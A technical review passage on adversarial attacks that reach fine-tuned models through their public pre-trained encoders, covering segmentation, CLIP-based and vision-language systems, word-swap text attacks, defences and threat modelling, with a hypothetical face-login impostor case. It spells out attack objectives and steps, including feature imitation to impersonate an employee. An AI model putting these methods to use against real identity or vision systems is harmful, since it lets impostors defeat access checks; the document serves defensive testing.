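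Attack-SAM was weaker on every task, doing about one fifth to three fifths as much damage as the basic encoder attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attack on the whole model overfits to that model. A new decoder can't be the only reason, because Attack-SAM was also weaker on the last task, which used Grounded SAM, and Grounded SAM appears to use SAM's original encoder.

The shadow result is less certain than it looks in the table. Xia and colleagues report an error rate of 1.43% for the same kind of student on the same dataset with no attack, so the apparent effect of Attack-SAM on this task is no larger than the difference between two research groups' baselines. Its effect on road mapping is much larger and harder to dismiss.

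The road model seems to be the fully fine-tuned one, since Qin and colleagues mention students with original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders, and the other tasks use the first two. If so, even the basic encoder attack did serious damage despite full fine-tuning.

The paper's own method looks for a whole region of adversarial images by finding several altered versions of an image whose weighted averages also disturb the encoder. It also moves the altered image's features towards the average for 40 of SAM's training images. On the shadow task, this second step raised the error rate from about 6% to 11.5%. This supports the idea that differences between the teacher's and student's images can weaken an attack, though the evidence was weaker in image classification.

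An attack made on one version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) may not transfer to another. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) tested adversarial images made on one version against variants with different architectures. Most variants performed worse as the attack grew stronger, but some, such as MobileSAM, were more resistant.

### Systems built on CLIP

CLIP's image encoder is part of many larger systems. LLaVA, for example, connects it to the language model Vicuna (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, 2026). *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked only the vision encoders of such systems and found that this was still effective and took much less memory and time. If a developer keeps a public encoder frozen, an attacker can craft the attack on the public copy without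 using the language model.

Adversarial images made using CLIP can be much less effective against a model fine-tuned from it for a task with dense outputs. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, studied DenseCLIP, an object detector whose developers fine-tuned CLIP's encoder. They altered images by running PGD on CLIP with a budget of 8 levels per pixel, then gave them to both models. CLIP ranked the correct caption first for 46.24% of the original images but only 0.1% of the altered ones. DenseCLIP's average precision fell only from 24.0 to 20.3.

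This attack nearly destroys the teacher's performance but hardly affects the student. Two other attacks designed for CLIP did little better, lowering the detector's precision to 20.4 and 18.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that captions depend on the whole image, while detection depends on local detail. CLIP compares each caption with a single vector that summarises the image, so an attack can change that vector but leave much of the local information intact. SAM's decoder, by contrast, uses the encoder's local features directly, which may be why attacks on that encoder transfer better to dense tasks.

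The experiment doesn't show that DenseCLIP is safe from teacher-aware attacks, because the CLIP-only attacks target the match between images and text, and none specifically targets the local features a detector needs. Liu and colleagues' own attack lowered the detector's precision to 5.1, but it used DenseCLIP's gradients, which an attacker with access only to the teacher wouldn't have.

Lu and colleagues found that attacks on a public encoder could change many of the answers that models give to questions about videos. They attacked SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, and tested the videos on LLaVA-NeXT, which uses it. Averaged over three tasks, their attack changed 61.39% of the answers that had been correct, and a simpler feature attack with momentum changed 59.05%. But when they attacked a different encoder, LanguageBind, and tested the videos on VideoLLaVA, the momentum attack changed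 only 3.84%, while I-FGSM changed 33.31%. Each task had only 100 videos, and only questions the model had answered correctly counted, so these rankings may not be reliable.

An attacker may not need the exact encoder. The method in *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) searches for a perturbation that works across CLIP encoders and the systems built on them. When Lu and colleagues tested this attack on LLaVA-NeXT, it changed 32.18% of correct answers, not far below the 36.86% that I-FGSM changed using SigLIP itself. Lu and colleagues' own attack, with twice the usual budget, also changed 48.8% of correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from GPT-5 mini on one task. This shows some transfer to commercial systems, but not that either company used SigLIP.

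Transfer between vision-language systems can also fail. *VEAttack* (2025) found that perturbations made on the encoders of two such systems, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, rarely worked on other models. The paper suggests that these encoders' features have moved far from CLIP's.

### Text and the problem of discrete edits

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but there is no slightly different version of a word. Language models represent words as vectors, and moving a vector along the gradient usually gives a point that corresponds to no word. A gradient can still help the attacker compare replacements. If g is the gradient for a word with vector v, replacing it with a word whose vector is v′ changes the loss by roughly

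$$g\cdot(v'-v)$$

But this estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word is often a large one. The attacker must therefore test the replacement and check that the sentence still makes sense.

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, studied classifiers built on GloVe, a public collection of word vectors, and BERT, a public model that represents whole passages. GloVe has no output labels, so an ordinary label-based attack on it isn't possible. Their attacker has the teacher's weights and can send a limited number of queries to the student, which returns a probability for each class. The attack on GloVe students has four steps:

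1. Submit 1,000 common words to the student and score each by how strongly it favours one class.
2. Train a small model on the GloVe vectors to predict scores for other words.
3. Find the words in a text that most favour its current class.
4. Replace them with nearby GloVe words that favour the target class and are the same part of speech.

The attack replaced at most 20% of the words and succeeded about 95% of the time on film reviews and 80% on news articles classified as real or fake. The student models in the news test used fine-tuned word vectors. When the developer froze the vectors instead, the attack succeeded only about 65% of the time.

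This is the opposite of the usual image result. The attacker's small model predicted word scores better for the frozen student, with 89.3% accuracy against 62.4%, but the attack was no stronger. Pal and Tople explain that the attack depends mainly on which words the student treats as important, which the attacker learns partly through queries. The results show that these students are vulnerable, but give little evidence of how much of that comes from the teacher.

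The success rates also depend on treating the edited texts as equivalent to the originals. Pal and Tople claim that people couldn't tell the difference, but in one review "terrible acting" became "unspeakable directing" and "terrible plot" became "unspeakable assassination". Words with nearby GloVe vectors often appear in similar contexts but don't necessarily mean the same thing.

A text attacker also needs suitable words for the target class, which can limit the classes they can choose. Image attackers can instead combine tiny changes to many pixels. When Pal and Tople considered the 300 nearest words for each replacement, they could make a student model classify all the political posts they tested as recreation, but only 3% as computing.

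Their attack on a BERT student is closer to feature imitation. They added sentences from a real news article to fake articles, moving BERT's representation of each one towards that of the real article. The student's accuracy on the fake articles fell from 100% to 61%. The developer had fine-tuned BERT at a very low learning rate, so the student's representations probably stayed close to the teacher's. But the additions also made each article partly real, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of matching BERT's features.

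For generative language models, research from December 2025 found that access to a base model raises the risk to models fine-tuned from it.

### Which parts of the image result carry over

The table shows what each of the main comparisons can test. Only two include an attack on the teacher's own outputs.

| Study | Teacher | How the developer adapted it | What the attacker has | Attack on the teacher's outputs |
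|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, action detection | VideoMAE | Frozen or fine-tuned encoder | Teacher and video | None |
| Xia and colleagues | SAM | LoRA or adapters, with a new decoder | Teacher, ordinary photographs and the image | None |
| Qin and colleagues | SAM | Original, adapter-tuned or fully fine-tuned encoder | Teacher, the image and 40 SAM training images | Attack-SAM |
| Liu and colleagues, CLIP-only attacks | CLIP | Fine-tuned for object detection | Teacher, the image and captions | PGD on caption matching |
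| Pal and Tople, GloVe | GloVe | Frozen or fine-tuned word vectors | Teacher and limited queries to the student | None possible |

An attacker can damage a student through features it shares with a public encoder, and this finding carries over best. The video and segmentation results support it for frozen encoders and several kinds of fine-tuning. They also suggest that an attack designed to survive changes in the encoder can recover much of the strength a basic attack loses.

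In segmentation, only one whole-model method directly supports the claim that attacks on outputs transfer less well than attacks on features. The DenseCLIP result shows that an attack on outputs can transfer poorly, but it doesn't include a comparable attack on CLIP's local features. The GloVe experiments on text can't test the claim.

These studies don't vary the number of frozen layers one at a time, so they don't show whether attacks work best at the last frozen layer, as they did on some image classifiers. The video and segmentation attacks in the table aim only to make the output worse, so they don't test whether an attacker with access to only the teacher could make a segmentation student draw a chosen mask, or make a video detector report a chosen action at a chosen time.

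## Which defences weaken attacks that go through the teacher?

A developer can make the student's features differ from the teacher's, so that adversarial images made using the teacher no longer fool the student. Or the developer can make the student resist small changes to an image, whichever model the attacker used to find them. Both approaches have sharply reduced attack success rates, but the first doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains the student or a close copy of it.

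Testing only with images made on the teacher can't separate these effects. Such images rarely fooled the students that Chin and colleagues trained from random weights without using the teacher. Nothing in that training makes a network robust, so an attacker with the weights of one of these students could presumably fool it as easily as any other network.

### Changing the input

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the student unchanged. The system deletes a random share of the pixels, classifies what remains, and does this three times. It returns the majority label, or a random result if all three differ. Deleting pixels can spoil the precise pattern that an adversarial image depends on, while a face usually stays recognisable.

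Dropping about 40% of the pixels reduced the face student's accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4% and the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. For the noise-sensitive iris student, dropping 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy by more than a third, yet targeted attacks still succeeded 55.5% of the time and untargeted attacks always succeeded.

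An attacker can prepare for this defence by including the dropout in the optimisation. If m is a random mask that deletes pixels, the objective becomes

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{m}\, D\big(T_K(m\circ x'),\,T_K(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x_s)<P$$

The altered image must then match the target on average over many masks, so it can't depend on a few particular pixels. Wang and colleagues mention this countermeasure themselves.

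Other ways of altering the input have done little better against newer attacks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, tested nineteen kinds of image corruption, including blur, noise and JPEG compression, on student models that classify traffic signs. The success rate of the AdvEncoder attack stayed above 40% with every corruption, even at the highest severity. At the mildest setting, simulated fog and snow reduced accuracy on clean images by more than 50% on average.

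### Retraining the student away from its teacher

Wang and colleagues also tried changing the student's weights. They unfroze every layer and retrained on the student's own data, with a condition that its features at layer K differ from the teacher's by at least a set amount:

$$\min\;\text{classification loss}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x}\big\|\,|W_s|\circ\big(T_K(x)-S_K(x)\big)\big\|_2 > D_{th}$$

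S_K(x) is the student's feature vector. |W_s| weights each feature by the total strength of its outgoing connections, so differences in important features count for more. The developer raises the threshold D_th as long as accuracy remains acceptable.

Retraining lowered the face student's accuracy to 95.69% and the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.87%. The iris student's accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%, while targeted success fell to 12.6%. After retraining, the 2018 fingerprint test also failed to identify the right teacher. Retraining the face student took two hours instead of a few minutes.

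Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises. An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of its own class, so it can still succeed after retraining that keeps the attacker from reaching a chosen class without reducing the disturbance. The iris student's sensitivity to noise may be enough to explain its errors, but the face student tolerates noise fairly well.

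The training condition itself allows this. It compares the student with the teacher on ordinary images and puts no limit on how far an altered image's features can move within the student. In an extreme case, the student could add the same large vector c to every feature vector:

$$S_K(x)=T_K(x)+c\;\Rightarrow\; S_K(x')-S_K(x)=T_K(x')-T_K(x)$$

The two models would then be as far apart as the developer wanted, and the constants in the head could cancel c, yet every attack on the teacher would work as before. Distance from the teacher therefore doesn't make a student robust by itself. The actual retraining did more than increase that distance, since targeted success fell by two thirds.

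Wang and colleagues argue that attackers have no clear way around this defence because they can't repeat the retraining without the student's training data. However, the defence does little to stop an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

### Using several models

If a developer trains several students from different teachers and lets them vote, an image made for one teacher may not fool the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest this without measuring it, and also suggest how to attack it. With n teachers, the attacker minimises the total mismatch:

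$$\min_{x'}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(T_i(x'),\,T_i(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x_s)<P$$

Here T_i gives the features of teacher i at the layer under attack. Earlier work fooled ensembles by optimising against all their members together, but it had full access to them. The attack is harder here because the attacker must target several teachers within one perturbation budget. But if three students decide by majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only two.

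Wu and colleagues' 2019 defence lets a single model reject an image, instead of having the models vote. It adds many models called differentiators, each of which distinguishes just two of the student's classes. To build one, the developer removes the connections and filters that images of those two classes barely activate, then retrains what is left. When an image arrives, the student labels it, and the system randomly picks five differentiators whose two classes include that label. If any of the five gives a different label, the system rejects the image.

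The attacker in the main tests had the teacher but no access to the student, as in 2018. Wu and colleagues also retested the two earlier defences.

| Defence | Faces: accuracy | Faces: targeted success | Faces: untargeted success | Signs: accuracy | Signs: targeted success | Signs: untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Random dropout | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
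| Retraining away from the teacher | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Differentiators | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

Only the differentiators stopped most untargeted attacks on both tasks, although dropout did so on traffic signs. The differentiators did better partly because the system may reject an altered image, which is easier than labelling it correctly. The dropout row for faces uses a much heavier setting than the one that left 91.4% accuracy in 2018.

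The differentiators raised the time per image from 0.54 to about 2.11 seconds on one processor core. Wu and colleagues put the extra memory at 3%, but this looks far too low. They allow 14.25 MB to record which connections the developer removed. That is exactly one bit for each connection in the two largest layers of a standard VGG16, so it covers only one differentiator. Their face task has 83 people, which makes 3,403 pairs, and storing a record for each pair would take about 48 GB without compression.

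They also attacked the student directly, with FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and a similar attack called DeepFool. These fooled the undefended face student at least 97.9% of the time, but no more than 6.7% with the defence in place. The attacker in this test knew the student's weights and didn't know about the differentiators, so the result partly shows that images made on one model failed on others. (When the same attacks used the teacher instead, most succeeded about 2% of the time, so stopping those says little for a defence.)

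An attacker with exact copies of the pruned models did much better, with 80.1% untargeted and 26.2% targeted success on faces. For an attacker without the pruning ratios, the rates were 40.0% and 10.1%. These figures seem to describe attacks on a single differentiator. If an image had an independent 80.1% chance of passing each of five differentiators, it would pass all five about a third of the time. The real chance could be higher, because similar models tend to fail together and the attacker could optimise against several at once. The system also draws new differentiators for each input, so the attacker can resubmit an image and may get a set that is easier to fool.

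### Learning from the teacher without copying its weights

*Renofeation* (Chin et al., 2020) proposes a defence of the same name. The developer starts the student from random weights and trains it to keep its features close to the teacher's. That alone left some students quite vulnerable. To stop the student from matching the teacher too exactly, the developer also randomly drops 10% of the features during training and, at the end, averages the weights from many points in training.

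The table gives averages over the five tasks for ResNet-18 students. The attack through the teacher and its very large budget are the same as in the earlier results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.56% | 56.45% |
| Full fine-tuning, features held close to the teacher's | 83.02% | 74.27% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 81.72% | 54.70% |
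| The same, with adversarial training, dropout and weight averaging | 83.17% | 33.44% |
| Renofeation | 81.72% | 6.87% |
| Random weights, no use of the teacher | 67.95% | 5.54% |

Renofeation therefore kept the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and nearly all the protection of training from scratch. The dog student was an exception, with 78.11% accuracy compared with 81.84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training from random weights also took 90,000 steps instead of 30,000.

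The method still worked reasonably well with little data. When Chin and colleagues kept a third of the training images, Renofeation students averaged 72.73% accuracy and the attack fooled them 9.30% of the time. Students trained from scratch on the same images averaged 39.17%.

The comparison with adversarial training favours Renofeation because every attack was built using the teacher. Adversarial training is also meant to protect against attacks built using the fine-tuned model itself, which this experiment doesn't measure. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses prior knowledge of where the attack will come from. They didn't test an attacker who knows about Renofeation. Such an attacker could train a random network to match the teacher's features in the same way, then make adversarial images on that copy.

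### Fine-tuning on adversarial images

In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem. Adversarial training is meant to make the student itself robust, but the developer has to let enough of the student change. When Zhou, Li and colleagues adversarially trained only the head, two universal attacks on the encoder still succeeded more than half the time on average. The encoder was frozen, so the attacker could move its features as easily as before. Adversarially training the entire model helped more, but clean accuracy fell notably because the encoder lost some of what it had learned in pre-training.

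Their own method, Gen-AF, works in two stages:

1. Fine-tune the encoder and head on adversarial images, with a much lower learning rate for the encoder. A penalty keeps the distances between altered images' features similar to those between the original images' features.
2. Disturb the weights of one layer at a time and measure how much the adversarial loss rises. Freeze the layers where it rises most, and fine-tune the others on clean images to recover accuracy.

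The attackers in the paper's threat model know nothing about the student's task, but the best-informed one has both the encoder and its pre-training data. In tests without that data, AdvEncoder attacked students built on ten CIFAR10-trained encoders. The students' accuracy under attack, averaged over six tasks, ranged from 65.35% to 87.38% depending on the encoder.

Robustness may not account for all of this, because the defended student had apparently also learned the task better. For one encoder, BYOL, the defended animal classifier was right 91.48% of the time under attack, while an undefended one was right 83.22% of the time on clean images.

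Another possible weakness of the printed algorithm is that it makes the adversarial images once, before fine-tuning begins, whereas standard adversarial training makes new ones as the weights change. A student can learn to handle a fixed set of adversarial images and still fail on adversarial images made with its final weights.

Lei, Yang and Zhang claim that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but the two figures seem to come from different encoders. In Zhou, Li and colleagues' results, 81.99% is the accuracy of an undefended STL10 student whose encoder was trained on CIFAR10. The 68.69% figure is for a student that used Gen-AF and an encoder trained on ImageNet. The matching undefended student reached 62.81%, so Gen-AF probably raised clean accuracy in this case.

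### Combining robust and ordinary encoders

ZePAD, the defence that Lei, Yang and Zhang published in February 2026, combines adversarial training with several models. The developer fine-tunes two public encoders on adversarial images and trains a third encoder locally on clean ones. Each has its own head. If m_i is the highest label probability from model i, the system weights that model's answer by

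$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

A model that is 90% confident gets about six times the weight of one that is 50% confident. Lei, Yang and Zhang expect the local encoder to be more confident on clean images and the adversarially trained encoders on altered ones.

In the main tests, the attacker knew one of the public encoders and its pre-training data, and used AdvEncoder with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table shows accuracy on clean images, then on attacked images, averaged over eleven encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10.

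| Student's task | No defence | ZePAD tuned on the student's task | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.63%, 52.03% | 82.51%, 73.13% | 84.86%, 73.19% |
| Ten kinds of animal | 88.52%, 54.22% | 98.14%, 88.46% | 92.13%, 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18%, 17.22% | 94.51%, 74.93% | 83.30%, 55.00% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.09%, 33.15% | 73.41%, 62.48% | 65.33%, 51.34% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.41%, 13.11% | 94.59%, 86.97% | 77.12%, 59.47% |

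The paper calls this a "zero-sacrifice" defence because clean accuracy mostly holds or improves. However, the undefended students appear to use the public encoder unchanged, while ZePAD also learns features from the student's own images. A fairer baseline would get the same extra training. ZePAD must also run three encoders for every image.

Much of the protection comes from using more than one encoder. In a test on animal photographs with a DINO encoder, the undefended student had 35.46% accuracy under attack. Adding the other two encoders without any adversarial training raised this to 59.40%, and the full defence reached 74.71%. So about 24 of the 39 percentage points gained came from adding encoders the attacker hadn't targeted.

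Lei, Yang and Zhang also describe a "white-box" attacker, who knows both public encoders and their pre-training data but doesn't have the local encoder. The term usually means access to the whole deployed model. Average accuracy under this attack ranged from 52.35% to 89.10% across six tasks. With one pair of encoders, accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell to 30.75%.

A better-informed attacker could exploit the weighting. If the local encoder were 99% confident in a wrong label and the other two were each 60% confident in the right one, the local encoder would get about 73% of the weight and determine the answer. An attacker without access to the local encoder's parameters would have to train a substitute on similar data and optimise the attack for high confidence.

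The defence also weakens as the budget grows. For five encoders on CIFAR10, average accuracy under attack fell from 79.46% with a budget of 10 levels to 57.75% with a budget of 16.

### Robustness inherited from the teacher

A developer might avoid some of this work by starting from a teacher that someone else has adversarially trained. Chin and colleagues point to a 2020 method by Shafahi and colleagues that transfers such a teacher's robust features to the student and is meant to defend against attackers with full access to the student.

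How much robustness carries over depends on the features. Suppose that no permitted change to an image can move a frozen encoder's features by more than ρ. With a single-layer head, the student must keep the correct label y if, for every other label j,

$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot E(x)+b_y-b_j > \|w_y-w_j\|\,\rho$$

The left side is the difference between the two labels' scores, and the right side is the most an attacker can subtract from it. This limit holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the student.

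Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make ρ small, though. It protects the teacher's labels, so it may stabilise the features only in the direction that affects those labels. In the earlier example, the teacher's margin is 2, the student's is 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.1. If an attacker can move the features by 1 unit in the teacher's direction but 5 units at right angles to it, the teacher is safe. The student could lose up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.995 × 5, or about 5.1, far more than its margin. Because the student's direction differs from the teacher's, a new head can weaken inherited robustness just as it can weaken a generic attack.

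The last column of the ZePAD table gives some evidence on this, because the public encoders were adversarially trained on CIFAR10 and the students then did other tasks. For STL10, which has nearly the same classes, accuracy under attack was as good as after tuning on STL10 itself. It was about 20 points lower for traffic signs and 27 points lower for house numbers. Clean accuracy fell too, but by less, so the students had also lost some robustness. These students combined several encoders, so the results can't show how much protection a single robust teacher would give.

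## What should the threat model of a fine-tuned system say?

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, so that a developer can judge a system's security against it. For a fine-tuned system, it is easy to reason like this:

1. The student is private.
2. Adversarial examples made on the teacher don't fool it.
3. Therefore the student is safe.

Both premises held for Wang and colleagues' face-recognition student: it was hidden from the attacker, and Carlini-Wagner images made on its teacher almost never fooled it. Yet images made to match a target's internal features in the same teacher fooled it 92.6% of the time. The student was private only in a weak sense, since nearly all its weights were public, and the Carlini-Wagner test had covered only one attack.

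### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a developer runs one attack on 1,000 images and none of them fools the student. If the attack's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack works on fewer than about 0.3% of similar images. That limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, applies only to this attack.

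The bound can be too low even for the same attack. If the 1,000 images show 20 people 50 times each, and success depends almost entirely on the person, the developer has effectively run about 20 trials, and the bound rises to 14%. Attackers can also choose a face that already resembles the target instead of a random one.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the developer has first seen the attack work elsewhere. The developer can check that the attack moves the teacher's features as intended, then try it on a frozen-encoder student that is known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, the code or the settings may be at fault.

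The attack also needs enough time. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They note that papers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of optimisation steps, whereas a real attacker wants the best result within the time available. When they gave the attacks equal running time instead, some took more steps and succeeded more often.

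Testing only the attack designed for a particular setting can also understate the risk. Suya and colleagues studied models that return their top label and its confidence, and allowed 100,000 queries for each targeted attack. Their new attack, which uses the confidence score, clearly beat the best earlier attack of that kind. But an older attack that uses only the label did better still in most of the comparison.

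Developers of defences have often made the same mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), describes how researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and later defeated 13 other defences with attacks adapted to them. It recommends that anyone who proposes a defence also try hard to break it.

### Do the existing taxonomies cover this case?

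Suya and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can query the model before the final attempt, how much its answers reveal, how closely their data resembles the model's training data, and how much data they have. They treat public pre-trained models as an indirect source of data and sort these models by how much their training data overlaps with the target's.

This works badly when the target contains the pre-trained model's own weights. Targeted imitation worked about equally well on the face and iris students, which both had frozen encoders. Yet the iris student would look like the harder target, because its teacher would probably count as no overlap and the face student's as partial overlap. For these attacks, the shared weights mattered far more than the shared data.

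The NIST taxonomy comes closer because it describes gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, as well as white-box and black-box attackers. One common assumption is that a gray-box attacker "knows the feature representation", which fits someone who has downloaded a student's frozen encoder. But Vassilev and colleagues pair this knowledge with access to data distributed like the training data, which an attacker working through the teacher may not need.

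In the March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the section on transfer mostly concerns substitute models that the attacker trains, and the section on supply chains concerns data and models that somebody has tampered with. Neither describes a known teacher with a hidden student as a separate case. The OECD's entry for the work (2026) still listed this edition in May 2026.

A developer can reasonably call the attacker gray-box, but should add that the attacker has the exact teacher and lacks the student's head. Calling the attacker only "black-box" would leave out the most important fact about the system, which is that the attacker has the teacher.

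### Six things to record

| What to record | Details to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Its exact release, who can get its weights or features, and where anyone has named it publicly | An attacker needs the teacher or something similar |
| Changes to the copied layers | Which layers the developer trained, any added parts, and how far the student still responds like the teacher | Changes can weaken an attack, but don't always |
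| Label overlap | Every label that the teacher and student share | An ordinary targeted attack on the teacher can aim at a shared label |
| The harmful error | For each use, whether harm requires a particular label or any wrong answer | Some defences stop targeted attacks but leave untargeted ones |
| Queries | What the system returns, when it locks, what resets the count, and whether one person can use several accounts | Repeated attempts let the attacker learn or simply get lucky |
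| Control of the input | Whether the attacker supplies a file or appears before a camera, and who or what else checks it | This decides which changes are possible |

Recording the teacher also helps when somebody publishes a new attack on it, because a firm that doesn't know what its models came from can't tell whether it is affected. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop with over 400 participants, whose report stressed detailed records of deployed models and third-party dependencies. The workshop covered AI incidents in general, not this attack, but the same records help with both.

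"Fully fine-tuned" isn't enough for the row on changed layers, since it can describe a student that has barely moved. The developer can measure how each encoder responds to an image x and a version x′ altered using the teacher. With T and S as the teacher's and student's encoders, the movements are

$$d_T=T(x')-T(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_S=S(x')-S(x)$$

The developer can then report the length ratio ‖d_S‖/‖d_T‖ and the cosine of the angle between d_S and d_T. Both are 1 for a frozen encoder and for a student that merely adds a constant to every feature.

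If the ratio is close to 1 but the cosine is low, the features have moved about as far but in a different direction. This would probably hurt imitation more than it would hurt an untargeted attack. Neither number can replace attacking the student itself, because a head may respond strongly to a small movement in the features.

### An invented case: identity checks at a firm

A hypothetical firm has 500 employees who log in remotely. It downloads a public image encoder, freezes it and trains a new head with one label for each employee. To log in, an employee types their name and submits a photograph, as a file or through a phone app. The system accepts the photograph if the model's predicted label matches the name. It returns only "match" or "no match" and locks an account after three failures in a row. Nobody looks at the photographs, but separate software rejects pictures taken of screens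 or printed photographs, as well as copies of pictures submitted before.

The firm also uses a second head on the same encoder to check job applicants against 40 people it has dismissed for fraud. An engineer has named the encoder in a public talk, and the firm's website has a photograph of every employee.

The harmful error differs between the two uses. An impostor can log in only if the system labels them as one particular employee, while a dismissed person who applies again only needs to avoid being labeled as themselves.

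**An impostor with an ordinary photograph** copies an employee's picture from the website and uploads it. This attack requires no machine learning, so the firm should test it first. If the separate software doesn't reject the copy, the attacker doesn't need an adversarial example.

**An impostor who imitates features** is the most serious attacker for the login system. They take a new photograph of themselves and alter it until its features match those of the victim's picture from the website. The altered image still looks like a new photograph, so the separate software may accept it.

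The attacker can also test an altered picture without querying the firm. They run it and all 500 website photographs through the encoder, then check whether its output is closer to the victim's than to anyone else's. This test only approximates the firm's head, but it helps them discard poor attempts.

The firm can't estimate its risk from a published average. When Lei and colleagues used CIFAR10 for the attacker's images and animal photographs for the student's task, targeted success ranged from 21.20% to 98.25% across ten encoders. Those encoders were small and none of the tasks involved faces, so the firm has to test its own encoder. Even at 21.20%, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 51% chance of getting in.

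A dismissed person could apply for a job with a photograph of themselves, altered to push its features away from their original values. They don't need anyone else's photograph. The attack is realistic because the encoder is public and almost any wrong answer is enough.

An attacker who **reuses a generic attack on the teacher** can't choose whom to impersonate, but the attack may still work on the applicant check. The firm can easily test this attack, and should let it use the whole perturbation budget when testing.

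An attacker who relies on queries typically needs fewer than 1,000 of them with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A colleague could try two pictures under the victim's name each day and let the victim's normal login reset the count of failed attempts, so 1,000 queries would take 500 working days. This attack is a low priority for the firm, but it should still count failures over a longer period, because an attacker who can spread queries across many accounts would be much faster.

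**An attacker with the student's weights** would need a break-in or inside help, because the model runs on the firm's server. The firm should still test this attack, because it already has the weights and the result shows how bad the damage could be. If the model ran in the phone app instead, anyone could try to extract it. Suya and colleagues note that even a model encrypted on the attacker's own device can allow unlimited queries.

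### Choosing the tests

The firm's main test should be feature imitation on the login system, with source faces that include lookalikes as well as random people. An attack should count as a success whenever the system matches one person's picture to another person's name. The baselines should be unaltered pictures of impostors and pictures with random noise as large as the attack's changes.

For the applicant check, the firm should run untargeted feature attacks at several layers, using only pictures of dismissed people that the system recognises before the attack. It should also attack both heads directly with the student's gradients. All of these tests should allow visible changes, since nobody looks at the pictures.

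The number of trials should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. An attacker who makes three attempts on each of 500 accounts makes 1,500 in total. At a success rate of 0.1%, that gives about a 78% chance of getting into at least one account. Zero successes in 1,000 trials can't rule out a 0.1% success rate.

To expect less than one success in 1,500 attempts, the firm needs an attack success rate below 0.067%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 4,500 trials without a success, or nine source faces for each employee. Trials that share a target aren't fully independent, so even 4,500 may be too few.

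The firm's threat model for an outsider could then read:

> The attacker has the exact encoder and a photograph of every employee, but doesn't have either head. They can prepare pictures on their own computer, change any pixel in a file and submit three pictures per account. The changes can be visible. The login system fails if it matches a picture of one person to another person's name. The applicant check fails if it misses a dismissed person.

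### If the firm changes or hides the encoder

| Attacker | Frozen public encoder | Public encoder, fully fine-tuned | Private encoder, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor with an ordinary photograph | Realistic | No change | No change |
| Feature imitation | Most serious for login | Still realistic, success uncertain | Must use a different encoder or gain access to this one |
| Untargeted feature attack | Most serious for applicants | Still realistic, success uncertain | Must use a different encoder or gain access to this one |
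| Query-based attack | Slow | No change | No change |
| Attack with the student's weights | Worst case | Still the worst case | Still the worst case |

Full fine-tuning changes the likely result of the imitation test, but the firm still needs to run it, because targeted attacks have succeeded against fully fine-tuned students at rates from 1.1% to nearly 100%. The firm would also have to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning, because a different learning rate or dataset could leave the encoder closer to the public version.

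Against someone who has the new weights, the firm would still need a defence such as adversarial training.

A private encoder blocks attacks through the teacher more directly, as long as the firm doesn't publish it or sell access to its features. If the firm made the encoder by fine-tuning a public model, the encoder is itself a student, and the middle column applies. Attackers can also try a similar public encoder, though their success is less predictable.

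Limiting queries helps keep an encoder private, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around such limits. The firm should therefore decide in advance what it would do if the encoder leaked.

### Does a real attacker control the pixels?

Most of the image experiments altered digital files. Someone standing in front of a camera can't adjust each pixel by a few levels, and changes in angle, lighting and focus can spoil a precise pattern. The published success rates may therefore be a poor guide to how often an attack would fool a camera at an office door.

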